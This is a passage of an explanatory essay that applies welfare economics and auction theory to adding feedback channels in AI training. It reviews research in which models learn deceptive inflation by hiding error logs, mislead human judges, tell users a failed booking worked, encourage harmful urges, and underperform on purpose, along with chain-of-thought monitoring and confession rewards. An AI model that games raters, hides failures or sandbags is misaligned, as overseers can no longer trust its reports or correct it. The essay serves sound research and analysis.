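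The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political choices less (by 0.18).

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's list. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the other side. Nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

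If the true objective includes exposing people to opposing views, this list may serve it worse than the algorithm's. Users accurately reported what they wanted to see, but their answers didn't indicate the value of seeing something else.

A small change largely solved the problem. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so tweets often tied, and the researchers had chosen among tied tweets at random. When they chose the less hostile ones instead, hostile content fell much further, and users saw no more from their own side than on Twitter's list. Hostility affected only choices between tweets that the user had rated equally, so the change didn't override anything the user had asked for.

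These rankings were exploratory. Each drew on only about twenty tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of those for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. The study also can't show how writers would adapt if a platform adopted the new ranking.

### What auction theory says about saying more

Economists have studied richer messages in auctions and other *mechanisms*, which are rules that turn people's messages into an outcome. In *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm (2008) prove that the best welfare a mechanism can achieve rises as participants can say more, by a particular measure of expressiveness. The result concerns the best equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own message.

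Search advertising auctions show the benefit. Each advertiser normally submits one bid for all the positions on a search page. That works badly when some advertisers want the top position and others prefer the middle, because a single bid can't express the difference. In simulations, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm found that a slightly more expressive auction removed almost all of the resulting loss.

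However, richer messages can also create bad equilibria. Milgrom (2010), in *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, found that limiting advertisers to one bid in the same kind of auction removes the lowest-revenue equilibria.

In an invented example, a page has two positions, which bring 200 and 100 clicks. Ann's shop values a click at 7, Ben's at 5 and Cara's at 3. In the richer auction, the shops can bid separately for each position, and the winner pays the next-highest bid per click. Suppose Ann bids 7 for the top position only, Ben bids 5 for the lower position only, and Cara doesn't bid. Ann and Ben each win a position and pay nothing, so the search company earns nothing. Ben would have to pay 7 a click to take the top position, and Cara would have to pay at least 5 a click for either, so nobody gains by changing their bids.

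Now suppose each shop can submit only one bid. The highest bidder gets the top position and pays the second-highest bid, and the second-highest bidder gets the lower position and pays the third-highest bid. Ben has to bid at least 3 to keep the lower position, because Cara could profitably outbid him if he bid less. His bid also sets the price Ann pays for each of her 200 clicks. The company earns at least 600 in every equilibrium.

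Milgrom gives a condition under which limiting messages removes some equilibria without creating new ones. His example shows a narrower kind of harm than the market theorems do, because the money the search company loses in the richer auction stays with Ann and Ben. An earlier paper, *Simplified Mechanisms with Applications to Sponsored Search and Package Auctions*, finds that the low-revenue equilibria can also be inefficient, and that they become more likely when bidding has a cost, since Cara, for instance, has no reason to pay to place a bid she expects to lose.

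Both findings can hold for the same auction, because Benisch and colleagues' theorem describes its best equilibrium and Milgrom's example concerns its worst. They apply to AI training only when people choose their feedback to influence the result, not when a paid rater simply reports an honest opinion.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters have a stake in the result, perhaps because they use the model themselves or want it to favour their politics. Suppose five raters judge two answers, A and B. The developer either counts votes or adds up the strength of preference that raters claim for each answer, on a scale up to 10.

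| True preferences | Better answer | Vote | Honest strengths | B's supporters claim 10 | Everyone claims 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three prefer A by 1, two prefer B by 4 | B | A | **B** | **B** | A |
| Four prefer A by 2, one prefers B by 3 | A | **A** | **A** | B | **A** |

Bold type marks the correct results. In the top row, a vote gives the wrong result, and honest strength ratings correct it. In the bottom row, a vote gives the correct result, but on the richer scale one rater can overturn it by exaggerating, since a claim of 10 outweighs four honest claims of 2.

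Raters can't gain by lying in a vote between two answers, but on the richer scale, exaggerating can help a rater and never hurts them. If all raters exaggerate, the scale produces the same results as a vote. If only some do, it can produce worse results, as in the bottom row.

A developer can make exaggeration less effective by rescaling each rater's amounts to have the same spread, as Whitfill and Slocum do, so that a rater gains nothing by inflating every answer equally. But a rater could still inflate only the answers on a favourite topic. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could give raters a fixed budget to divide across all the prompts, so that a large claim on one would leave less for the others. The bonuses they paid raters for agreeing with each other may also have distorted answers by encouraging raters to guess what others would say.

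Comparisons are also open to manipulation once training combines many of them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large harm under existing RLHF methods. They also prove that, with k raters, any method that always makes honesty the best policy can do k times worse than the best possible result in the worst case. They propose a method based on medians that leaves raters little to gain from lying and approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and judgements grow, under certain assumptions about the data.

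The table of five raters shows both sides of this trade-off. Preferences for A count as positive, preferences for B count as negative, and the median decides the winner. In the bottom row, the median is 2 whether the lone supporter of B claims a strength of 3 or 10, so A wins and exaggerating doesn't change the result. In the top row, the median is 1, so A wins again, and the developer loses the correction that honest strengths would have provided.

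## Does overseeing part of an AI's behaviour improve the rest?

Even raters with no reason to exaggerate can judge only what they see. Suppose again that doctors audit an assistant's medical answers and nobody audits its relationship advice. Good behaviour might spread, so that an assistant that learns not to bluff about drug doses stops bluffing in general. Alternatively, its other answers might get worse as its effort goes into medicine, or its faults might reappear in areas nobody audits.

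In the multitask model, checking some tasks can make behaviour on the unchecked ones better or worse, depending on whether effort on one kind of task helps or hinders work on the other. Which happens has to be tested, and the best evidence is about people, because economists have been able to assign audits and prizes at random.

### Auditing village roads

In 2003 and 2004, about 600 villages in Java were each preparing to surface a dirt road, typically with about $8,800 of public money. Each village normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) told randomly chosen villages before work began that they were certain to be audited.

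To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared their estimate of each road's cost with the amount the village claimed to have spent. The missing share of spending was 27.7 per cent in villages without a promised audit and 19.2 per cent in villages with one. The estimated drop ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about 8.

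The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. About 30 per cent of households had someone in paid work on the project. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have such work in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely.

This looks like corruption moving to the unchecked part of the project. An innocent explanation is that officials who feared the auditors hired people they trusted to work hard. Olken thinks this is less likely, because the audits didn't significantly help other well-connected villagers get work, and because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs. But he calls the evidence for nepotism only suggestive.

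The net effect was probably still good. Olken estimates that an audit cost society about $500, including villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes. He also counts the $468 that officials could no longer steal as a loss, because they would have spent it. The other effects were worth $1,213, mostly because the roads would last longer. That leaves a gain of $245 per village.

The estimate leaves out nepotism. Unskilled wages are about a fifth of a road's cost, or roughly $1,800, so nepotism would have to waste about a seventh of those wages to cancel the gain. This seems unlikely, since giving a job to an official's cousin mostly moves a wage from one villager to another.

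Olken also tested a different kind of partial oversight by inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Missing wages fell from about 37 to 18 per cent, but missing spending on materials barely changed. The villagers who came had a personal interest in their own pay, while the whole village shared the loss of sand and gravel. Materials cost more than three times as much as unskilled labour, so total theft hardly fell.

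In a later paper with the same main title, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) find that official audits and villagers' monitoring interfered with each other. Monitoring by villagers greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was due, but had no effect where one was. The researchers argue that a credible official check can discourage people from doing their own checking. By analogy, an AI developer who adds an audit should check whether other reviewers become less careful.

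### Prizes for test scores

A field experiment also resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers paid by test scores. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. For two years, a charity offered teachers in 50 of these schools, chosen at random, prizes such as suits and tea sets if their pupils did well in the district's exams. The prizes were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. The prize formula gave every absent pupil a very low score so that schools would not keep weak pupils away.

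| Outcome in the second year | Effect of the prizes |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Scores on the district exams | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Scores on separate exams that earned no prizes | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Share of pupils sitting the district exams | +7 percentage points |
| Share of pupils dropping out of school | No clear change |
| Teachers' attendance and homework set | No clear change |
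| Test-preparation sessions | More |

About two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. In most subjects an absent pupil counted as scoring 15 out of 100, while a pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25. Teachers could therefore raise the school's average through exam attendance alone. A year after the prizes ended, the gain on the formula had almost disappeared.

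The contrast between the two sets of exams is consistent with narrow coaching, but the estimates are imprecise and it could be due to chance. Teachers' accounts don't help to explain it. Three-quarters of those interviewed said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported no difference.

The prizes didn't clearly damage anything Glewwe and colleagues measured, contrary to what opponents of test-based pay would predict. One reason may be that teachers were absent about 20 per cent of the time before the programme, so they could add preparation sessions without cutting lessons. The harmful examples in the multitask model mostly assume that total effort is fixed, which wasn't true in these schools.

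The programme's value depends on what the scores mean. J-PAL's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* reports an improvement of 6.29 standard deviations per $100 in the second year, summed across pupils, but no long-run effect. That is a large gain for the money. But Glewwe and colleagues point out that better exam technique may win one child a secondary school place that would otherwise have gone to another. If so, the public gains little.

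### When raters see only part of the work

Olken's auditors missed the hiring because nobody had asked them to look at it. Raters in RLHF can similarly miss what an assistant does in the background, such as reading web pages or running commands. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out which behaviour training rewards when raters miss these actions.

Let G be the true value of what the assistant did, and G_obs the value a rater infers from what they saw. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it trains the assistant to raise G_obs. The two can differ in either direction:

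G_obs = G + overestimate − underestimate

Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that RLHF favours with the truly best behaviour, and define two ways the favoured behaviour can fail. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the work by more on average than they would under the best behaviour, so the work looks better to them. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the work by less, but proving its quality reduces its true value.

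If RLHF favours behaviour that isn't truly best, and wouldn't favour the truly best behaviour, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof needs only the equation above. The favoured behaviour has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. (The theorem assumes that what raters see depends only on what happened, with no randomness.)

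In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author, explained the two failures to Daniel Filan using his childhood chores. Deceptive inflation is like sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification is like carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would look up from the television and see him working. An AI can meet the definition of deception without intending to deceive, if trial and error leads it to hide the dirt because that earns a better rating.

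In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software assistant installs drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install a second program, which is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages during the attempt, and people rate a hidden failure at −6. Raters read only the log, so if it shows nothing after the drivers, they can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Their suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

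The table applies the paper's formulas to two situations. In the easy one, the second installation works half the time and suspicion is 50 per cent. In the hard one, it works a tenth of the time and suspicion is 90 per cent. Bold type marks the best choice in each column.

| Assistant's choice | Easy: true value | Easy: value to raters | Hard: true value | Hard: value to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
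| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easy situation, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. Half the time the installation works and everyone sees a total of 11. The other half, raters see a blank log, which could mean that the assistant stopped (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), so they value it at −2, halfway between the two. Their average is therefore 4.5 when the true average is 3, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

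If suspicion rose above five-sixths, hiding errors would no longer improve the assistant's ratings, and it would learn the right behaviour. In the hard situation, suspicion is already higher than that and causes a different mistake, called overjustification. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but that leaves the log blank, and raters suspect a hidden error. It therefore attempts the second installation with the log visible, even though the attempt isn't worth making. When the second installation works less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right choice.

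Filan suggested that someone worried about what an AI is doing might welcome some overjustification, since it provides information in exchange for the lost value. That is fair, but the developer in the hard situation would lose 3.5 in value to learn that an installation that should not have been tried had probably failed.

Lang and colleagues also tested a repaired version of RLHF that accounts for what raters can see and what they believe. In four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose badly, the repaired version found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the easy situation above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the developer can't learn from raters' comparisons that one way of succeeding is no better than the other. The repair also requires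 the developer to know what raters believe, which is hard to find out for real people.

### Answers that look right

An experiment seemed to show that models trained this way can mislead real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The rewards were substitutes that took less effort than careful human judgement. Wen and colleagues scored answers with one of two reward models, and rewarded programs for passing the two easiest of about 34 tests for each problem.

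They then asked people who had no part in the training to judge outputs from before and after it, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
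| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct. The programming task is the closest match to partial oversight, and checking programs against two easy tests did little to improve their results on the other 32. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the models improved, and their mistakes misled people much less often.

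*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the experiment and found serious problems in its code. The reward models for the question-answering task didn't receive the passage each question was about, so they couldn't reward answers for being true. The model in training received a passage cut so short that, for about 87 per cent of questions, it didn't contain the answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

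Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy rose only slightly, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as the reward went up. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, and the other changes also mattered. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately shown the reward models only part of the text, because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen all of it either.

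Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the programming task, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object that ordinary RLHF doesn't usually withhold this much information. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how often commercial training produces models that mislead people. But the rerun gives some reason to think wider oversight helps. Once the reward model could compare an answer with the passage, and the trained model could read the passage too, answering correctly became a practical way to score well.

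### Feedback from users who are easy to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users rather than raters. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a destructive urge and rewarded it for agreeing with them, and the chatbot learned to encourage the urge. In another, when a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked.

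When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the therapist chatbot also learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved properly only with the other 98 per cent. The sound feedback from most users did not protect that 2 per cent.

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues then mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, but the chatbot scored better on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

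They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them. Williams and colleagues regard this as a backfire, because users would eventually have discovered the lie, while a nudge is hard to spot. It isn't obvious that users are worse off, though, because someone who gives up on a trip has lost less than someone who arrives at the airport without a ticket.

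No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so the experiments can't show how common the problem is in a commercial product. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a few real users would reward such behaviour, which is plausible.

### What spreads, and what doesn't

Williams and colleagues' chatbots provide evidence that behaviour spreads, but much of what spread was bad. Harmful habits learned in one setting consistently carried over to similar settings, and often to quite different ones. Anthropic reported broader spread in 2025. Language models that had learned reward hacking in its training environments also became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up that work with code and models that others can inspect. Misalignment was rare in their experiments and the margins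 of error were wide, so some of the results are hard to interpret.

Good behaviour can also spread to situations an AI wasn't trained on. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' main experiments had already been through its maker's safety training, and it behaved well in nearly all of their settings before they trained it further. Its maker is unlikely to have trained it on those particular conversations, so most of this good behaviour had probably carried over from others. The chatbot began to behave badly once users' ratings rewarded bad behaviour.

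The calibration reward that Damani and colleagues tested in 2025 is a cleaner example, because they measured its effect on questions outside the training data. The reward made the model more honest about its confidence on those questions, whether it had trained on HotpotQA or on mathematics. Its accuracy on them was higher than without the reward when it had trained on HotpotQA, but lower when it had trained on mathematics.

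## When is it safe to add a channel?

After 1956, economists looked for reforms that would raise welfare even if other failures remained. They found a few that work under certain conditions, and these translate fairly directly into advice about feedback channels. AI developers have also designed systems that avoid the problem, mostly by keeping a new channel out of the main sum of rewards.

### Channels that touch nothing broken

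*Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best* (Davis and Whinston, 1962) describes the simplest exception. If an economy is *separable*, meaning that its undistorted part doesn't interact with its distorted part, the ordinary rules still hold in the undistorted part. In the tax example, this is the case where c is 0, so the tea tax doesn't affect coffee.

Separability in training depends on whether qualities compete. In Wang and Huang's model they always do, because every quality draws on one budget of effort. Suppose instead that the assistant can get more effort for any quality at a cost of ½ per unit, so that it maximises

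Σ (aᵢ√eᵢ − ½eᵢ)

Each quality then equals its own weight, aᵢ. Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to accuracy's true worth of 1 adds 0.125 to the outcome, after subtracting the effort, whatever the other weights are.

Some real faults are close to separable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that begin too many answers with "Certainly". One extra test can fix this, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

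Such cases may be rare. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, accepts the exception but knows of few, if any, parts of a real economy that anyone has shown to be separable. Separability is at least as doubtful in a language model, because one network produces all the behaviour, and habits learned in one setting turn up in others. A team can add a channel at a small weight and check whether other scores change, but this won't reveal changes in qualities the team doesn't measure.

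### The largest distortion first

Hatta (1977) proved in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure* that a small country can gain by cutting its highest tariff to the level of its second highest. Tariffs must be the country's only distortion, and people must not buy less of any good as they get richer. The good with the highest tariff and any goods the country doesn't trade must also be substitutes for every other good. Kreickemeier and Raimondos-Møller (2006) call this way of cutting tariffs the *concertina rule* and describe it as one of the two most prominent rules for reforming tariffs step by step.

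The condition about substitutes matters. Suppose a country puts a high tariff on tea and a low tariff on coffee, and doesn't tax its own milk. People drink too much milk because only milk is untaxed. If they take milk in tea but not in coffee, the high tariff on tea also reduces how much milk they drink. Lipsey shows that in a case like this, cutting the higher tariff can reduce welfare once that tariff is close to the lower one.

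*Market Power and Income Taxation* (Kaplow, 2019) has a related result about markups, the amounts by which firms price above cost. If the government adjusts income tax to share out the effects, cutting one markup makes everyone better off when that markup is above a weighted average of the others, and worse off when it is below. If every markup is the same share of the price, the markups do no damage.

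The condition derived earlier from the three-quality model also compares one quality's ratio of effective weight to true worth with a weighted average. Unless all the ratios are equal, the highest is above the average, so lowering it to the second highest always helps, which is Hatta's rule. By the same reasoning, raising the lowest ratio to the second lowest always helps. Hatta's condition about substitutes always holds in the model because effort on one quality comes at the expense of the rest.

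The table applies these rules to the earlier case in which old rating data over-reward pleasantness and no channel measures long-term benefit. The best possible value is 1.732.

| Change | Pleasantness | Accuracy | Long-term benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.604 |
| Cut the highest weight to the second highest | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.667 |
| Raise the lowest weight to the second lowest | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | **1.698** |
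| Add another channel for pleasantness | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.528 |
| Halve every weight | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.604 |

A new channel is safest when it measures the most neglected quality. But that quality is often neglected because it is hard to measure, and the easiest channel to add is often similar to those the developer already has. If no new channel can measure the neglected quality, the developer can still reduce the largest weight.

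To use the rule, a developer has to know which quality is most overweighted, which requires at least a rough estimate of how strongly the assistant pursues the unmeasured qualities. The rule can also fail if qualities support each other. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.5 and the other two qualities have 1, but long-term benefit gets part of its weight as a by-product of accurate advice. If cutting accuracy's weight to 1 also lowers long-term benefit's weight to 0.5, the value falls from 1.698 to 1.667.

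### All distortions at once

The other well-known rule for piecemeal reform is to shrink every distortion in the same proportion. *Comment on The Welfare Loss from Price Distortion* credits this rule to Foster and Sonnenschein in *Price Distortion and Economic Welfare* (1970), and says they proved that it raises welfare fairly generally in an economy with a single consumer.

In the two-tax example, this works because every term in the loss, ½(t₁² + t₂² − 2c · t₁ · t₂), includes either the square of one tax or the product of both, so halving both taxes cuts the loss to a quarter. With taxes of 4 and 5 and c at 0.5, the loss drops from 10.5 to 2.625. The government doesn't need to know c to do this, although c determined whether abolishing the coffee tax alone was a good idea.

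The argument requires each set of taxes to lead to one definite outcome, and Foster and Sonnenschein found that the conditions for this are strict. The argument also assumes a single consumer, which is unrealistic for a country but suits a training run with one true objective quite well.

In Wang and Huang's model, lowering λ, the degree to which reward drives the assistant, shrinks all the distortions in proportion, though they don't present λ this way. The effective weight on a covered quality differs from its true worth by λ(r − w), and the weight on an uncovered quality differs by −λw, so halving λ halves every gap. If accuracy is the only rewarded quality, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the weights from 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and raises the value from 1.633 to 1.715. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model has roughly the same effect.

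But this works only because the model assumes that an unrewarded assistant already balances the qualities correctly. If the assistant flatters users before any reward is applied, holding it close to that starting behavior preserves the flattery. Lipsey also questions how anyone would measure an equal reduction in distortions of different kinds. The same problem arises here, because a biased rater, a badly chosen weight and a missing channel have no common unit.

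### Resetting every weight

A developer who re-optimises can give a new signal whatever weight works best, including zero, like an employer using the informativeness principle. So the developer doesn't need separability or a rule about which distortion to tackle first.

This guarantee is the strongest in theory but the hardest to use. In *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967), Davis and Whinston complained that economists had mostly studied second-best problems in an idealised world with an all-knowing policy-maker. A developer with the same knowledge would have little need for feedback channels. Real developers choose weights by training several versions and comparing them on some measure. If that measure omits long-term benefit, careful tuning will improve the score while still neglecting that benefit.

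Lipsey is more optimistic about small problems than about whole economies. He suggests that the relationship between an employer and an agent is often fairly contained, so people can try different incentives and compare the results. A training run is even more contained, since a developer can repeat it with a single change.

### Measuring without rewarding

A channel can't divert effort from anything if it isn't used in training. For instance, a developer might collect thumbs ratings and use them only to check finished models.

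Expert testing of the GPT-4o update was a channel of this kind. Some testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI overruled them. The company later promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch.

Developers still put some pressure on a measure they keep out of training when they use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains ten versions and picks the one that scores highest on a held-out measure. If the measure's errors vary as much as true quality and are unrelated to it, the winner's score will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations of true quality above the mean. Half of that lead is error, but the choice still improves true quality by about 1.1 standard deviations. Training directly on the measure would be riskier, because the model could learn to exploit its errors.

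The *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is another channel that developers can keep out of the reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as under no pressure except to be useful for the task. A monitor can read it for signs of cheating, but if training penalized those signs, the model might learn to leave them out and keep cheating.

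The drawback of holding a channel back is that the model doesn't learn from it. A developer who has good data on long-term benefit but uses them only for checking will find out that the assistant neglects long-term benefit, and will still need a way to fix that.

### Confessions with their own reward

Another option is to train on the new channel but apply its reward to a separate piece of behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions and objectives its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

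A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

OpenAI tried the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average across these tasks, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI reports that most of the failures to confess came from confusion, such as over ambiguous instructions, rather than from attempts to mislead.

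The most informative experiment deliberately used a weak judge. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge, which was bad at counting words, scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, which often fooled the judge. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

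Barak and colleagues explain the difference with an example. Suppose a hard programming task gives the model a 10 per cent chance of passing honestly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact line where the model cheated, which the judge can easily check. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than lying.

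This reasoning is weaker for harms that are hard to demonstrate. To check a model's claim that nothing went wrong, a judge has to check the whole answer, which it couldn't do well in the first place. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but stay silent on what they didn't think to ask. When they compared a newer version before and after training, its admissions became clearer on most tests but apparently got worse on one for deliberate underperformance. In most of the failures on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers.

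In economic terms, OpenAI has tried to make the new channel separable by rewarding confessions separately from answers. But the same weights produce both, so training on one could still change the other. The design also depends on commitment, as the farm owner's contract did. If developers began to lower the reward for answers in response to confessions, they would give the model an incentive to stop confessing.

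OpenAI acknowledges that confessions make misbehaviour visible but don't prevent it, and describes the work as a small proof of concept. Someone then has to act on the confessions without using them to penalise the model.

### Changing old scores instead of adding new ones

Sometimes the existing scores cause the problem, and a new channel would only compete with them. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is true of *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that admits uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

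They examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still rank it below a passable answer containing a falsehood. Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests and to state the new rule in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). With a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

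p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. (For 75 per cent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

A developer could leave ten old tests without a penalty unchanged and add one good hallucination test with a penalty. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, assumes that all eleven tests count equally and that the model can't tell which one it is taking.

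| Penalty on the new test | Confidence the new test asks for | Confidence at which answering pays overall | The same, if all eleven tests use the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 21% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% | 90% |

The old tests weaken the effect of the new one. When used alongside them, a test meant to make the model answer only when it is 90 per cent sure leaves it guessing whenever it is more than 45 per cent sure. If the model can tell the tests apart, it may learn to be careful only on the new one.

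Kalai and colleagues support their case with mathematics and a survey of tests, but they didn't train a model under the new rule. The calibration reward described earlier is better experimental evidence that changing how answers are scored can reduce overconfidence. Overconfidence was still common in November 2026, when *Wrong with Confidence* reported that 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question didn't specify its subject, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

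Anyone can publish a new test, but changing old scores requires agreement from the people who run the tests and rankings. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, though a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong birthday.

### Revising the objective along the way

The online platform in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example shows how people can gain by replacing an incomplete proxy at regular intervals. Suppose it starts with ad revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Rewarding only revenue and engagement helps until all four reach 5, where the total peaks at 20. If the reward never changes, the total ends at 14.1, as before. If the designers check again when revenue and engagement have reached 6 and the others have dropped to 3.74, they can bring the total back to 20 by rewarding diversity and well-being for a while. At each check they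 should favour whichever qualities are lowest, since those take the fewest resources to raise.

The designers never need to reward more than two qualities at a time, but they do need to measure all four at every check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure and that well-being is extremely challenging to measure. Designers may be able to afford an occasional survey even if they can't afford continuous measurement. They also have to check often enough. A model may also keep behaviors it learned under an earlier objective after the designers stop rewarding them.

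### A test with four training runs

None of these conditions is easy to verify in advance, so a team that wants to add a channel would benefit from testing it. In the cleanest design, the team trains four versions of the model, with and without the new channel, using both old and re-optimised channel weights in each case. With the old weights, existing channels keep their weights and the new one gets the weight the team would normally have chosen. The team then evaluates all four models on measures that none of them was trained on.

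OpenAI ran part of this comparison for confessions by training a control model the same way but without the confession channel. Teams are most likely to skip the runs with re-optimised weights, because finding good weights takes many training runs.

The invented examples used earlier would give these results on a perfect measure of the true objective.

| Example | Without the channel, old weights | With it, old weights | Without it, re-optimised | With it, re-optimised |
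|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings advice, adding pleasantness to accuracy | 19 | 16 | 19 | **22** |
| Three qualities, adding pleasantness to accuracy | 1.633 | 1.667 | **1.732** | **1.732** |
| Ten qualities, adding a second channel to the first | 3.051 | 3.000 | **3.162** | **3.162** |

In the savings example, the new channel makes outcomes worse at the old weights but better once the weights are re-optimised, so the team should keep the channel and reset the weights. A team that compared only the first two columns would have discarded a useful signal.

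With three qualities, adding the channel raises the value from 1.633 to 1.667, so a simple before-and-after comparison would favour it. But removing the excess reward for accuracy raises the value more, and the channel then adds nothing, because it was only making up for that mistake in the old weights. With ten qualities, the channel does harm at the old weights and adds nothing at the best ones, so the team can leave it out.

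A team might also find that, even after re-optimising in both cases, the model is worse with the channel than without it. Perfect re-optimising should prevent this, so the search for weights has probably failed. Alternatively, collecting the new signal may have made the old signals worse, as a longer form for raters might.

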